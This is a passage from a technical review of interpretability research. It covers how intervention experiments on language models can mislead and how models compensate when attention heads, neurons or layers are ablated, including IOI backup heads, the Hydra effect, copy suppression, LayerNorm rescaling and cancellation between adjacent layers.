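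Divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. If an intervention changes the activations from $h$ to $h + v$ and the next weight matrix $W$ gives $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$ and everything downstream stays the same. Divergence is also harmless if a later step uses only the sign of an activation and the intervention changes only its size.

Pernicious divergence activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations. In their example, four activations feed three ReLU units, and the network outputs "A" if the sum of the units is positive and "B" otherwise. A researcher adds the average difference between the activations of A and B inputs to the activations of each B input, expecting the output to change to "A".

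| Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B input plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B input plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both answers change as expected, but for the first B input the change comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. The experiment appears to confirm a mechanism that the network doesn't use. Activating unit 3 can also have delayed effects. When Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, and a signal from the context, the altered state switches to C once the signal exceeds 0.75, whereas an unaltered input would need a signal above 1.25.

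They emphasise that whether a divergence is pernicious depends on the claim being made. The backup $b$ in the ReLU network fits their definition of a hidden pathway exactly. Its activity would mislead someone studying how the intact network computes its output, but anyone who wants to know what deleting $p$ does needs to include it.

Their remedy is an extra term in the training of distributed alignment search. It penalises the distance between an altered state and the average of natural states that have the intended values, such as the same count:

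$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac12\|\hat h - h_{CL}\|^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, h_{CL})$$

Here $\hat h$ is the altered state and $h_{CL}$ is that average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this term a small weight reduced divergence without making the swaps less successful. In an artificial ten-class task, using a version of the term on its own cut the distance between natural and altered activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and swaps succeeded over 99% of the time either way. The learned directions also worked better on classes outside the training set.

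Grant and colleagues have no reliable way to tell which divergences are harmful, so their remedy reduces all of them. The remedy is also of limited use for ablation. Zero and mean ablation have no learned directions to adjust, and optimal ablation adjusts its constant to limit the loss, not to keep activations natural. Forcing the states to look natural could also keep a dormant backup from activating, which would hide a response that a prediction of ablation's effects has to include.

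### Recovery after corrupted input

Researchers can also compare the activations of a disturbed run with those of a normal run layer by layer. Garg and Beck (2026) did this in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, a September preprint, after damaging a model's input instead of its units. They trained small attention-only transformers to continue arithmetic sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then changed 10% to 90% of the numbers without changing the correct continuation. They also tested five language models of 1 to 32 billion parameters on questions in which they had deleted, replaced or misspelled words or added irrelevant sentences.

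At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the corrupted and clean states at the final position, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way. In the ten-layer transformer, the cosine stayed at about 0.95 at every layer when the model still gave the right answer, but fell gradually to about 0.40 by the last layer when it failed. Successful runs therefore mostly stayed close to the clean states at this position, rather than moving away and coming back. Among sequences with the same amount of corruption, the cosine separated successes from failures with a ROC-AUC of 0.80 to 0.95. It was less informative in the large language models, where successful and failed runs often had similar cosines.

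The positions that carried the information did change with depth. Garg and Beck copied clean activations into the corrupted run, one position at a time. In the first layer of the ten-layer model, this had about 20 times as much effect at corrupted positions as at clean ones. By the fourth or fifth layer, it had more effect at clean positions, and in late layers nearly all of the effect was at the final position.

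They also predicted whether a language model would fail on a corrupted question without comparing it to a clean run. They used a linear probe on the first layer's activations, trained on examples of success and failure, which reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.78. The equivalent for ablation would be to predict from the first layer after a deletion whether the final answer will change.

These results are only indirectly relevant to deleted units. When the input is corrupted, every head and MLP still works, and the remaining numbers in an arithmetic sequence often determine the next one. The model can therefore answer correctly because the prompt is redundant, not because later units change in a way that offsets the damage.

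*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) comes closer by adding a steering vector directly to the residual stream. The stream's cosine similarity with the undisturbed run then returned towards 1 over later layers. But the cosine can rise without any correction. Suppose the stream has length 10 and the added vector is perpendicular to it and equally long, so the cosine is 0.71. If later layers triple the original part and leave the added part unchanged, the cosine rises to 0.95 although the disturbance is as large as before. The paper also reports that the component along the added vector shrank exponentially. This is better evidence of active correction, provided that measure isn't itself relative to the stream's length.

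As a side check, Garg and Beck removed four, six or all eight heads from one layer of the small transformer. Accuracy on corrupted sequences, averaged over the choice of layer, stayed close to what it had been. Recovery in this model therefore doesn't seem to depend on a particular group of heads within a layer, though accuracy could have dropped sharply for one layer without changing the average much.

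## Experiments that measured self-repair in language models

Researchers usually study how later units respond to a deletion by comparing the deleted unit's direct effect with the total effect of ablating it. The difference is also the error in predicting the total effect from the direct effect measured in the intact model.

### The IOI circuit and its backup heads

The first well-known mismatch came from the IOI task. Wang and colleagues looked for the attention heads that help GPT-2 small predict "Mary" rather than "John". They used path patching, which copies a head's activation from another prompt and passes it only to chosen later units. The other prompts contained three unrelated names. They first looked for heads whose copied activation changed the logit difference without passing through any other head. They then looked for the heads that influence those heads, and continued back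 towards the start of the network.

They ended up with 26 heads in seven groups. In the usual notation, 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role on the IOI task |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first, which also reveals the repetition |
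| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute more noticeably once the name movers are gone |

There is strong evidence that the name movers copy the names they attend to. On average, they gave "Mary" 59% of their attention. The more a name mover attended to a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction (correlation above 0.81). Wang and colleagues also calculated from the weights what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For each of the three name movers, that name was among the five most promoted tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. With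 the sign of their output reversed, the negative name movers scored 98% on the same test.

The S-inhibition heads act mainly through the name movers, so measuring only their direct effects misses most of their influence. They carry two signals, one about where the repeated name first appeared and one about which name it is. When Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with ones in which both signals pointed to the wrong name, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16.

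For the name movers, by contrast, direct effects overestimate the damage from deletion. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.2, although their direct effects, the largest positive ones in the model, would predict that the task fails without them.

Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching in the ablated model. The two negative heads now counted less against "Mary", and 10.7 even counted slightly in its favour. Several other heads that had contributed little were now among the main contributors. Wang and colleagues labelled eight of these as backups because they were in no other group and had an effect above 2%, a choice they describe as somewhat arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours "John", and one attends to the second "John" and writes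 against it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports later measurements of 10.6, one of the four that resemble name movers, in which its direct contribution was 0.07 before the ablation and 0.21 after it.

Two of the eight heads, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot be backups in the strict sense. They are in the same layer as the earliest name movers, so no name mover's output reaches them. They write the same vectors whether or not the name movers are present, although the final rescaling can change how much those vectors affect the output.

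Wang and colleagues also tested, in effect, whether their circuit could predict how the full model responds to ablation. They removed the same heads from the full model and from the circuit (the 26 heads with all other heads mean-ablated) and compared the resulting logit differences. These were similar when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads. When they searched for the sets that would produce the largest gap, the two logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups, and nobody had an explanation for them. Like COAR's additive model, the circuit predicted typical ablations well but could be badly wrong about particular ones.

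When no heads inside the circuit were ablated, a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads matched the full model about as closely as the complete circuit did. A close match without ablation was therefore no evidence that the researchers had found the heads that would matter after ablation.

### Whole layers and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 had learned to compensate because its training used dropout, which favours networks that still work when parts are missing. McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it may have contributed in GPT-2.

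They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". For each prompt, they took the intact model's top-ranked token and measured how much each attention or MLP layer supported it at the final position. They calculated the layer's direct effect from the unembedding, with the final scaling factor fixed. To measure the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn. They measured the token's logit relative to the average over the whole vocabulary, so a shift common to all tokens would not count.

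McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect of deleting a layer to be at least as large as its direct effect, because deletion removes the layer's own contribution and might also disrupt later layers that rely on it. The total effect was smaller in most layers and on most prompts, and the two effects were poorly correlated except in late layers.

McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and recalculated the direct effect of every later layer. In their examples, ablating an attention layer such as layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Several late MLP layers lowered the logit of the top token in the intact model, and lowered it less after the ablation. They call this erasure, and these MLPs fit the definition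 of a counterweight.

The total compensation is the sum of these changes over all the later layers:

$$CE = \sum_{l\ \text{later}}\big(DE_l^{\text{ablated}} - DE_l^{\text{intact}}\big)$$

where $DE_l$ is the direct effect of layer $l$. McGrath and colleagues calculated this for every layer and prompt and compared it with the ablated layer's own direct effect. The relationship was strongest at attention layer 23 of 32, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. In the middle layers, where the responses were strongest, later layers made up for about 70% of the lost logit. In all layers after layer 13, compensation was incomplete on average.

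How well direct effects predict the damage from an ablation depends on the layer. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, so direct effects would badly underestimate the damage. The last few layers have few layers after them that can respond to an ablation, so direct effects predict the damage fairly well. In the layers between, direct effects overestimate the damage by a factor of about three, but consistently enough that a researcher could correct for it after measuring some ablations.

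That correction would be less accurate than the 92% figure suggests, because the damage is the difference between two large quantities, the direct effect and the compensation. If compensation averages 70% of the direct effect and a straight line explains 92% of its variance, the remaining damage is 30% of the direct effect, plus or minus all the unexplained variation in the compensation. The direct effect then explains only about 68% of the variance in the damage.

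The source of the compensation also changed with the depth of the deletion. After deletions in earlier layers, later attention layers contributed much of the compensation. At layer 23, where compensation was most predictable, almost all of it came from MLPs that reduced their opposition. These MLPs are counterweights, which are already active in the intact model.

These results come from deleting whole layers, a drastic change, in one model on one kind of prompt. The direct effects also cover only the logit of one token. McGrath and colleagues note that they can't tell from their experiments whether the responding attention layer replaces other features that the ablated layer used to supply or only that layer's effect on the answer.

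They also wondered why a model would learn to compensate for damage that never occurs in use. They conjectured, but did not test, that gradient descent sometimes breaks parts of a network during training, which would make robustness useful even without dropout.

### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained one kind of counterweight in detail. They studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers, on ordinary text from the web. The head's main job takes three steps:

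1. Earlier units predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict another "love".
2. Head 10.7 responds to this prediction in the residual stream by attending to the earlier "love".
3. It then lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

On the IOI task, the same mechanism looks like a mistake because the copied token is the right answer. The name movers promote "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit. If a researcher deletes the name movers, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" less.

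Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit difference and a negative head subtracts 1 in response. Deleting the name movers removes 3 directly, but the negative head stops subtracting 1, so the logit difference falls by only 2. This counts as self-repair of 1, even though the negative head adds nothing to the logit difference after the deletion.

McDougall and colleagues supported this account by analyzing the model's weights. They calculated how head 10.7 would change every logit if it attended to a single token. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten that the head suppressed most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the residual stream contained a prediction of just one token. For 95.7% of tokens, it attended most to the predicted token.

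In a test on real text, they removed everything the head did except copy suppression. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's output probabilities, measured by how far those probabilities moved from the intact model's. Measured instead by the absolute change in loss on each token, the share was only 45%. Copy suppression therefore describes the head's main role well but explains much less of its effect on individual tokens.

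### What copy suppression leaves unexplained

To measure how much self-repair comes from copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers on the IOI task and recorded how each later unit's direct contribution to the logit difference changed. If unit $c$ contributed $x_c$ before and $y_c$ after, its share of the self-repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum covers all the later units. The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, together accounted for 39%. The denominator is a net total, so units that got worse make it smaller, and the shares of the units that helped can add up to more than 100%.

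Nearly all of this 39% appears to be copy suppression. When McDougall and colleagues replaced only the signal that the negative heads receive from the name movers, those heads stopped attending more to "Mary" than to the first "John". The difference in attention fell to 0.08 for head 10.7 and to 0.0006 for head 11.10.

Simple relaxation doesn't fully explain the behavior of head 10.7, though. If the head only stopped opposing "Mary", its contribution to the logit difference would rise to zero at most, but Wang and colleagues found that it became positive. Perhaps the head attended to "John" instead on enough prompts, since lowering the logit of "John" also raises the logit difference.

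The remaining 61% of the self-repair came from other later units, including backup heads. McDougall and colleagues found that when name movers copy "Mary", the negative heads attend to the name more and the backup heads attend to it less. Deleting the name movers therefore makes the negative heads suppress "Mary" less and the backup heads copy it more.

The two types also respond to different signals. A name mover's output includes a component along the unembedding direction for "Mary", which raises her logit, and a component perpendicular to it. Removing the first component from the backups' input had little effect on most of them, though it should have switched them on if they were responding to the prediction of "Mary". Something in the perpendicular component seems to control them, but McDougall and colleagues could not identify it. That component also affects the negative heads, so the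 three-step account is incomplete for them too.

Direct effects can help predict self-repair from copy suppression, but not from most backups. A negative head has a large negative direct effect in the intact run, so a researcher can see that there is suppression that could be released. A gradient could also capture part of the response, because it passes through the negative head's attention. By contrast, a backup's small contribution doesn't indicate how much it could grow, and the name mover's direct effect measures only the component of its output that seems to matter least to backups.

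Another head can substitute for a removed suppressor. Head 11.10 also performs copy suppression, so when 10.7 is removed and "love" is still a likely prediction, 11.10 suppresses "love" more. McDougall and colleagues estimate that this path explains up to half of 10.7's indirect effect on the loss. They also found weaker copy suppression in some Pythia models trained without dropout. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one at a time and found that copy suppression fell towards zero while the contribution from backups grew.

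### Single heads on ordinary text

Because the IOI prompts are artificial and deleting a whole layer is a large intervention, Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on ordinary text. Their main experiment used Pythia-1B and a million tokens from the Pile, the model's training data. They resample-ablated each head and measured self-repair as the change in the correct next token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit.

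Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit of the correct token, and ablation removes all of that contribution.

| Change in direct effect | Change in logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | −2.0 | 0 | No net response from the rest of the model |
| −2.0 | −0.6 | 1.4 | The rest of the model made up for 70% of the loss |
| −2.0 | +0.3 | 2.3 | Overcorrection: the logit is higher than before |
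| −2.0 | −2.5 | −0.5 | Breakage: later units did worse without the head |

A prediction based on the intact direct effect would be −2.0 in every row. In the second row the logit fell by only 0.6, so the predicted drop is more than three times the actual drop. In the third row the prediction has the wrong sign.

This definition measures the head's indirect effect, the difference between the total change and the direct change, whatever its cause. A head that already caused later units to counteract it in the intact model therefore gets a positive score when deleted, even if no unit detects the damage.

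Many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B showed self-repair on average. To check that this involved each head's main function, Rushing and Nanda also looked only at the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. They again found self-repair in many late heads, in several models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families. Self-repair therefore also occurs outside IOI prompts, in models other than GPT-2, and when single heads rather than whole layers are deleted. It was incomplete on average, so ablating a repaired head still tended to lower the logit somewhat.

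Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M. Two heads, 22.11 and 20.6, showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. For the other two, 23.1 and 20.14, the change in the logit had no clear relationship to the direct effect. This was surprising for 20.14, which often had a large direct effect. On some tokens, self-repair exceeded the deleted head's contribution, and the model did better without the head.

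This makes a single correction factor much less useful than the Chinchilla results suggested. Multiplying every direct effect by 0.3 might give a reasonable average for a layer but would be wrong for many heads and most tokens. Rushing and Nanda reject the rule that later units repair 70% of every late head's effect.

Predictions of which heads matter are more reliable than predictions of effect size. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few heads have much larger effects than the rest, so even a large proportional error often leaves the same heads ranked highest. The argument is weaker for borderline heads, and it fails if later units compensate almost completely for the deletion of one important head and hardly at all for another.

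### The contribution from LayerNorm

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even in the last layer of Pythia models, where no later unit can respond to the deletion of an attention head. The attention heads and MLP in each Pythia layer run in parallel on the same input, so only the final LayerNorm comes after a head in the last layer.

LayerNorm's scaling factor is proportional to the length of the centred stream, so an ablation that shortens the stream enlarges everything that remains. Write $S$ for the scaling factor before the ablation and $S'$ for the factor after it. For a head in the last layer whose direct effect changes by $\Delta DE$, the change in the logit is

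$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

The first term is the boost to the original logit. The second is the lost direct effect, which the new factor also enlarges.

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 2.0, and ablation makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.04. The boost is $0.04 \times 15 = 0.6$ and the loss is $1.04 \times 2.0 = 2.08$, so the logit falls by 1.48. LayerNorm has repaired 0.52 of the 2.0 direct effect. With the same ratio and a direct effect of 0.5, the boost is still 0.6 but the loss is only 0.52, so the logit rises by 0.08. A small change in scale can therefore overcorrect when a head's direct effect is small.

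Deleting a head shrinks the stream most when the head's output points in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing a vector of length 2 from a stream of length 10 leaves a length of 8 if the two are aligned, but about 9.8 if the vector is perpendicular to the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda suggest that heads with large direct effects tend to be aligned with the stream because other units are predicting the same token.

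For other heads, they added up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLPs and attributed the rest of the self-repair to the final LayerNorm. On the tokens where each head mattered most, the LayerNorm's share averaged about 30% of the head's direct effect across many layers and models.

The 30% figure is a rough average. On some tokens the LayerNorm contribution was several times the direct effect, and on others it was negative, so Rushing and Nanda limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging. An average of 30% could mean that LayerNorm repairs 30% of the direct effect on every token, or that it repairs all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the rest. Rushing and Nanda warn that the second case is partly true, and treat the figure as a sign that LayerNorm matters, not as a measurement. The figure is also a share of the direct effect rather than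 of the self-repair. If later units and LayerNorm together made up for 70% of a direct effect, LayerNorm would account for 30 of those 70 points, or over 40% of the repair.

This part of self-repair is the easiest to predict. For a last-layer head in a Pythia model, the stream after the ablation is the intact stream plus the change in the head's output, so anyone with the weights and the replacement value can calculate $S'$ without running the ablated model. The formula then gives the exact total effect. For a head in an earlier layer, the same calculation is only approximate, because later units also change the stream.

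Alternatively, a researcher can freeze the scaling factor during the ablation, as Rushing and Nanda recommend. The intact direct effect then predicts the result better because the experiment excludes the rescaling. But the experiment measures something slightly different from the effect of ablation in the real network, which would have rescaled.

### Neurons that oppose a head less

Rushing and Nanda also looked inside MLP layers for the source of the response. They found single neurons that, like the MLP layers in McGrath and colleagues' experiments, oppose a head's contribution in the intact run and oppose it less when the head is deleted. They call this anti-erasure.

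One experiment in Pythia-160M ablated head 10.11, which comes just before the last MLP layer, and selected the 2% of tokens on which that MLP repaired the most. For each token, it identified the neuron that contributed most to the repair. In most cases, this neuron lowered the correct token's logit in the intact run and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole usually raised that logit, so its overall direct effect would not have shown that the neuron was lowering it.

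A few neurons often accounted for much of the self-repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of the 11,008 in the last MLP layer, made up for at least 10% of head 30.8's direct effect in over 40% of cases. However, the neurons that compensated most varied between prompts. For head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

These neurons are only part of the response. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the last MLP layer hardly changed after an ablation. The other 40% changed by small amounts, some raising the logit and others lowering it, and many of those changes cancelled out. Their method also selected the largest repairs and the neuron that helped most in each, so the results describe large repairs rather than typical ones.

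A researcher can find the opposing neurons in an intact run because their direct effects are negative. But a neuron may be opposing the head in question, another head that predicts the same token, or something else in the residual stream, and deleting the head will reduce the neuron's opposition only in the first case. The researcher therefore can't tell from direct effects alone which neurons will respond. The weights and gradients between the head and the neurons would help narrow them down.

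### The iterative inference hypothesis

These mechanisms explain how a model compensates, but not why models learn to do so. Rushing and Nanda discuss one possible explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer improves a running guess about the next token instead of performing a fixed step in a long chain. If several heads can make the same improvement, the first one makes it and later ones then contribute less. If the first head is deleted, a later head makes the improvement instead.

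The most direct of the three pieces of evidence comes from feeding a head's own output back into its input. Adding three times the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium to the residual stream it was about to read reduced the head's direct effect, and adding more reduced it further. This would be expected if the head's output also signals that its task is complete. For other heads, feeding the output back strengthened the direct effect, and some heads showed a mixture of the two.

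The other evidence concerns the IOI task. On more varied text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names in the intact model, so they don't act only when the name movers are deleted. They also start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read, which suggests that both groups respond to the same cue. But replacing the backups' input this way removes the effect of every unit between the name movers' input and the backups' input, so other changes could also have activated the backups.

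Some evidence also counts against the hypothesis. Rushing and Nanda have the impression that later units don't make up for the loss of previous token heads or induction heads, although they did not measure this systematically. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads can't do anything useful without a signal from earlier heads. The hypothesis may fit simple jobs that many heads can do, such as copying a name, better than jobs that require several steps in order.

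If it is right, predicting an ablation's effect requires knowing whether a later head could do the same job. Direct effects don't show this, because a head's direct effect is small both when an earlier component has already done the job and when the head could never do it. The weights-based copying test that Wang and colleagues used on the name movers might be a better clue if applied to every later head, since it shows what a head would do if it attended to a name.

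### Layers that offset the previous layer

Adjacent layers can oppose each other even when nothing has been deleted. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, counting attention and MLP as one layer. Over about 100,000 tokens from Wikipedia articles, the cosine similarity between adjacent layers averaged about −0.2 and was sometimes as low as −0.4. Layers further apart mostly added vectors in unrelated or similar directions.

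If two adjacent layers write vectors of equal length with a cosine of −0.2, the second cancels 20% of the first. This pattern of cancellation appeared in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. It was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model's layers. In OLMo 7B it was missing after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%, so it was learned during training and did not come from the architecture alone.

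A negative cosine doesn't prove that one layer responds to the other, since both might be responding to something earlier. Patrawala and colleagues therefore changed the first layer's contribution $a$ before it reached the next layer. The next layer received

$$x + (1+\alpha)\,a$$

where $x$ is the residual stream before the first layer, and $\alpha$ ranged from −1 (contribution removed) to 1 (contribution doubled). The opposition grew almost linearly as $\alpha$ increased and shrank as it decreased. With $\alpha = -1$, the cosine often became positive, especially in early layers, meaning that the second layer now wrote partly in the direction of the missing contribution. So it stopped opposing the first layer and also replaced a little of what it had written. Patrawala and colleagues caution that a complete removal takes the model far from its normal activations, and that this last response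 may have a different cause from the usual opposition.

They also examined which parts of a contribution the next layer cancels. They calculated the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes its response to small changes in its input, and found directions that the layer tends to reverse or reinforce. If the first layer writes 1 along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the next layer adds about $\lambda$ along it, leaving $1 + \lambda$.

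| Eigenvalue | Written by the first layer | Left after the next layer | What the direct effect counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, when the next layer opposed a layer's contribution, the directions that mattered most in that contribution had eigenvalues clustered near −1 and 0.5. When the next layer did not oppose the contribution, the eigenvalues clustered near 0. An opposing layer therefore removes some parts of a contribution completely and strengthens others. However, the fifty directions examined for each contribution accounted for only about 15% of its variance, so much of the contribution may not follow this pattern.

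A direct effect is calculated from the vector as the first layer wrote it, including the parts that the next layer erases. It therefore overstates the importance of directions with eigenvalues near −1 and understates the importance of those with eigenvalues near 0.5. The Jacobian includes the next layer's response in both cases, and researchers can calculate it without deleting anything. Such first-order predictions might stay accurate for large changes, because the response to $\alpha$ is nearly linear. However, the linear quantity is a cosine, which can change linearly even if the size and the other components of the response do not.

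The amount of opposition also depends on the text. Patrawala and colleagues counted how many of the 31 pairs of adjacent layers in Llama 3.1 8B had a cosine below −0.1 at each token. The count averaged 12.4 for line breaks and 7.6 for the word "sustainability", and it rose by about one for every thousand tokens of preceding text. A correction to direct effects fitted on short passages of prose could therefore be wrong for long documents or lists of numbers.

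Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a layer adds several possible features and the next layer, which can gather more context, removes the wrong ones. They measured only changes in the residual stream, so we don't know how much of the opposition they found would count as self-repair by Rushing and Nanda's measure, which depends on the logit of the correct token. GPT-2 does not show the pattern, so opposition between adjacent layers cannot explain its backups on the IOI task, and a rule for correcting direct effects in GPT-2 may not work in Llama or Qwen.
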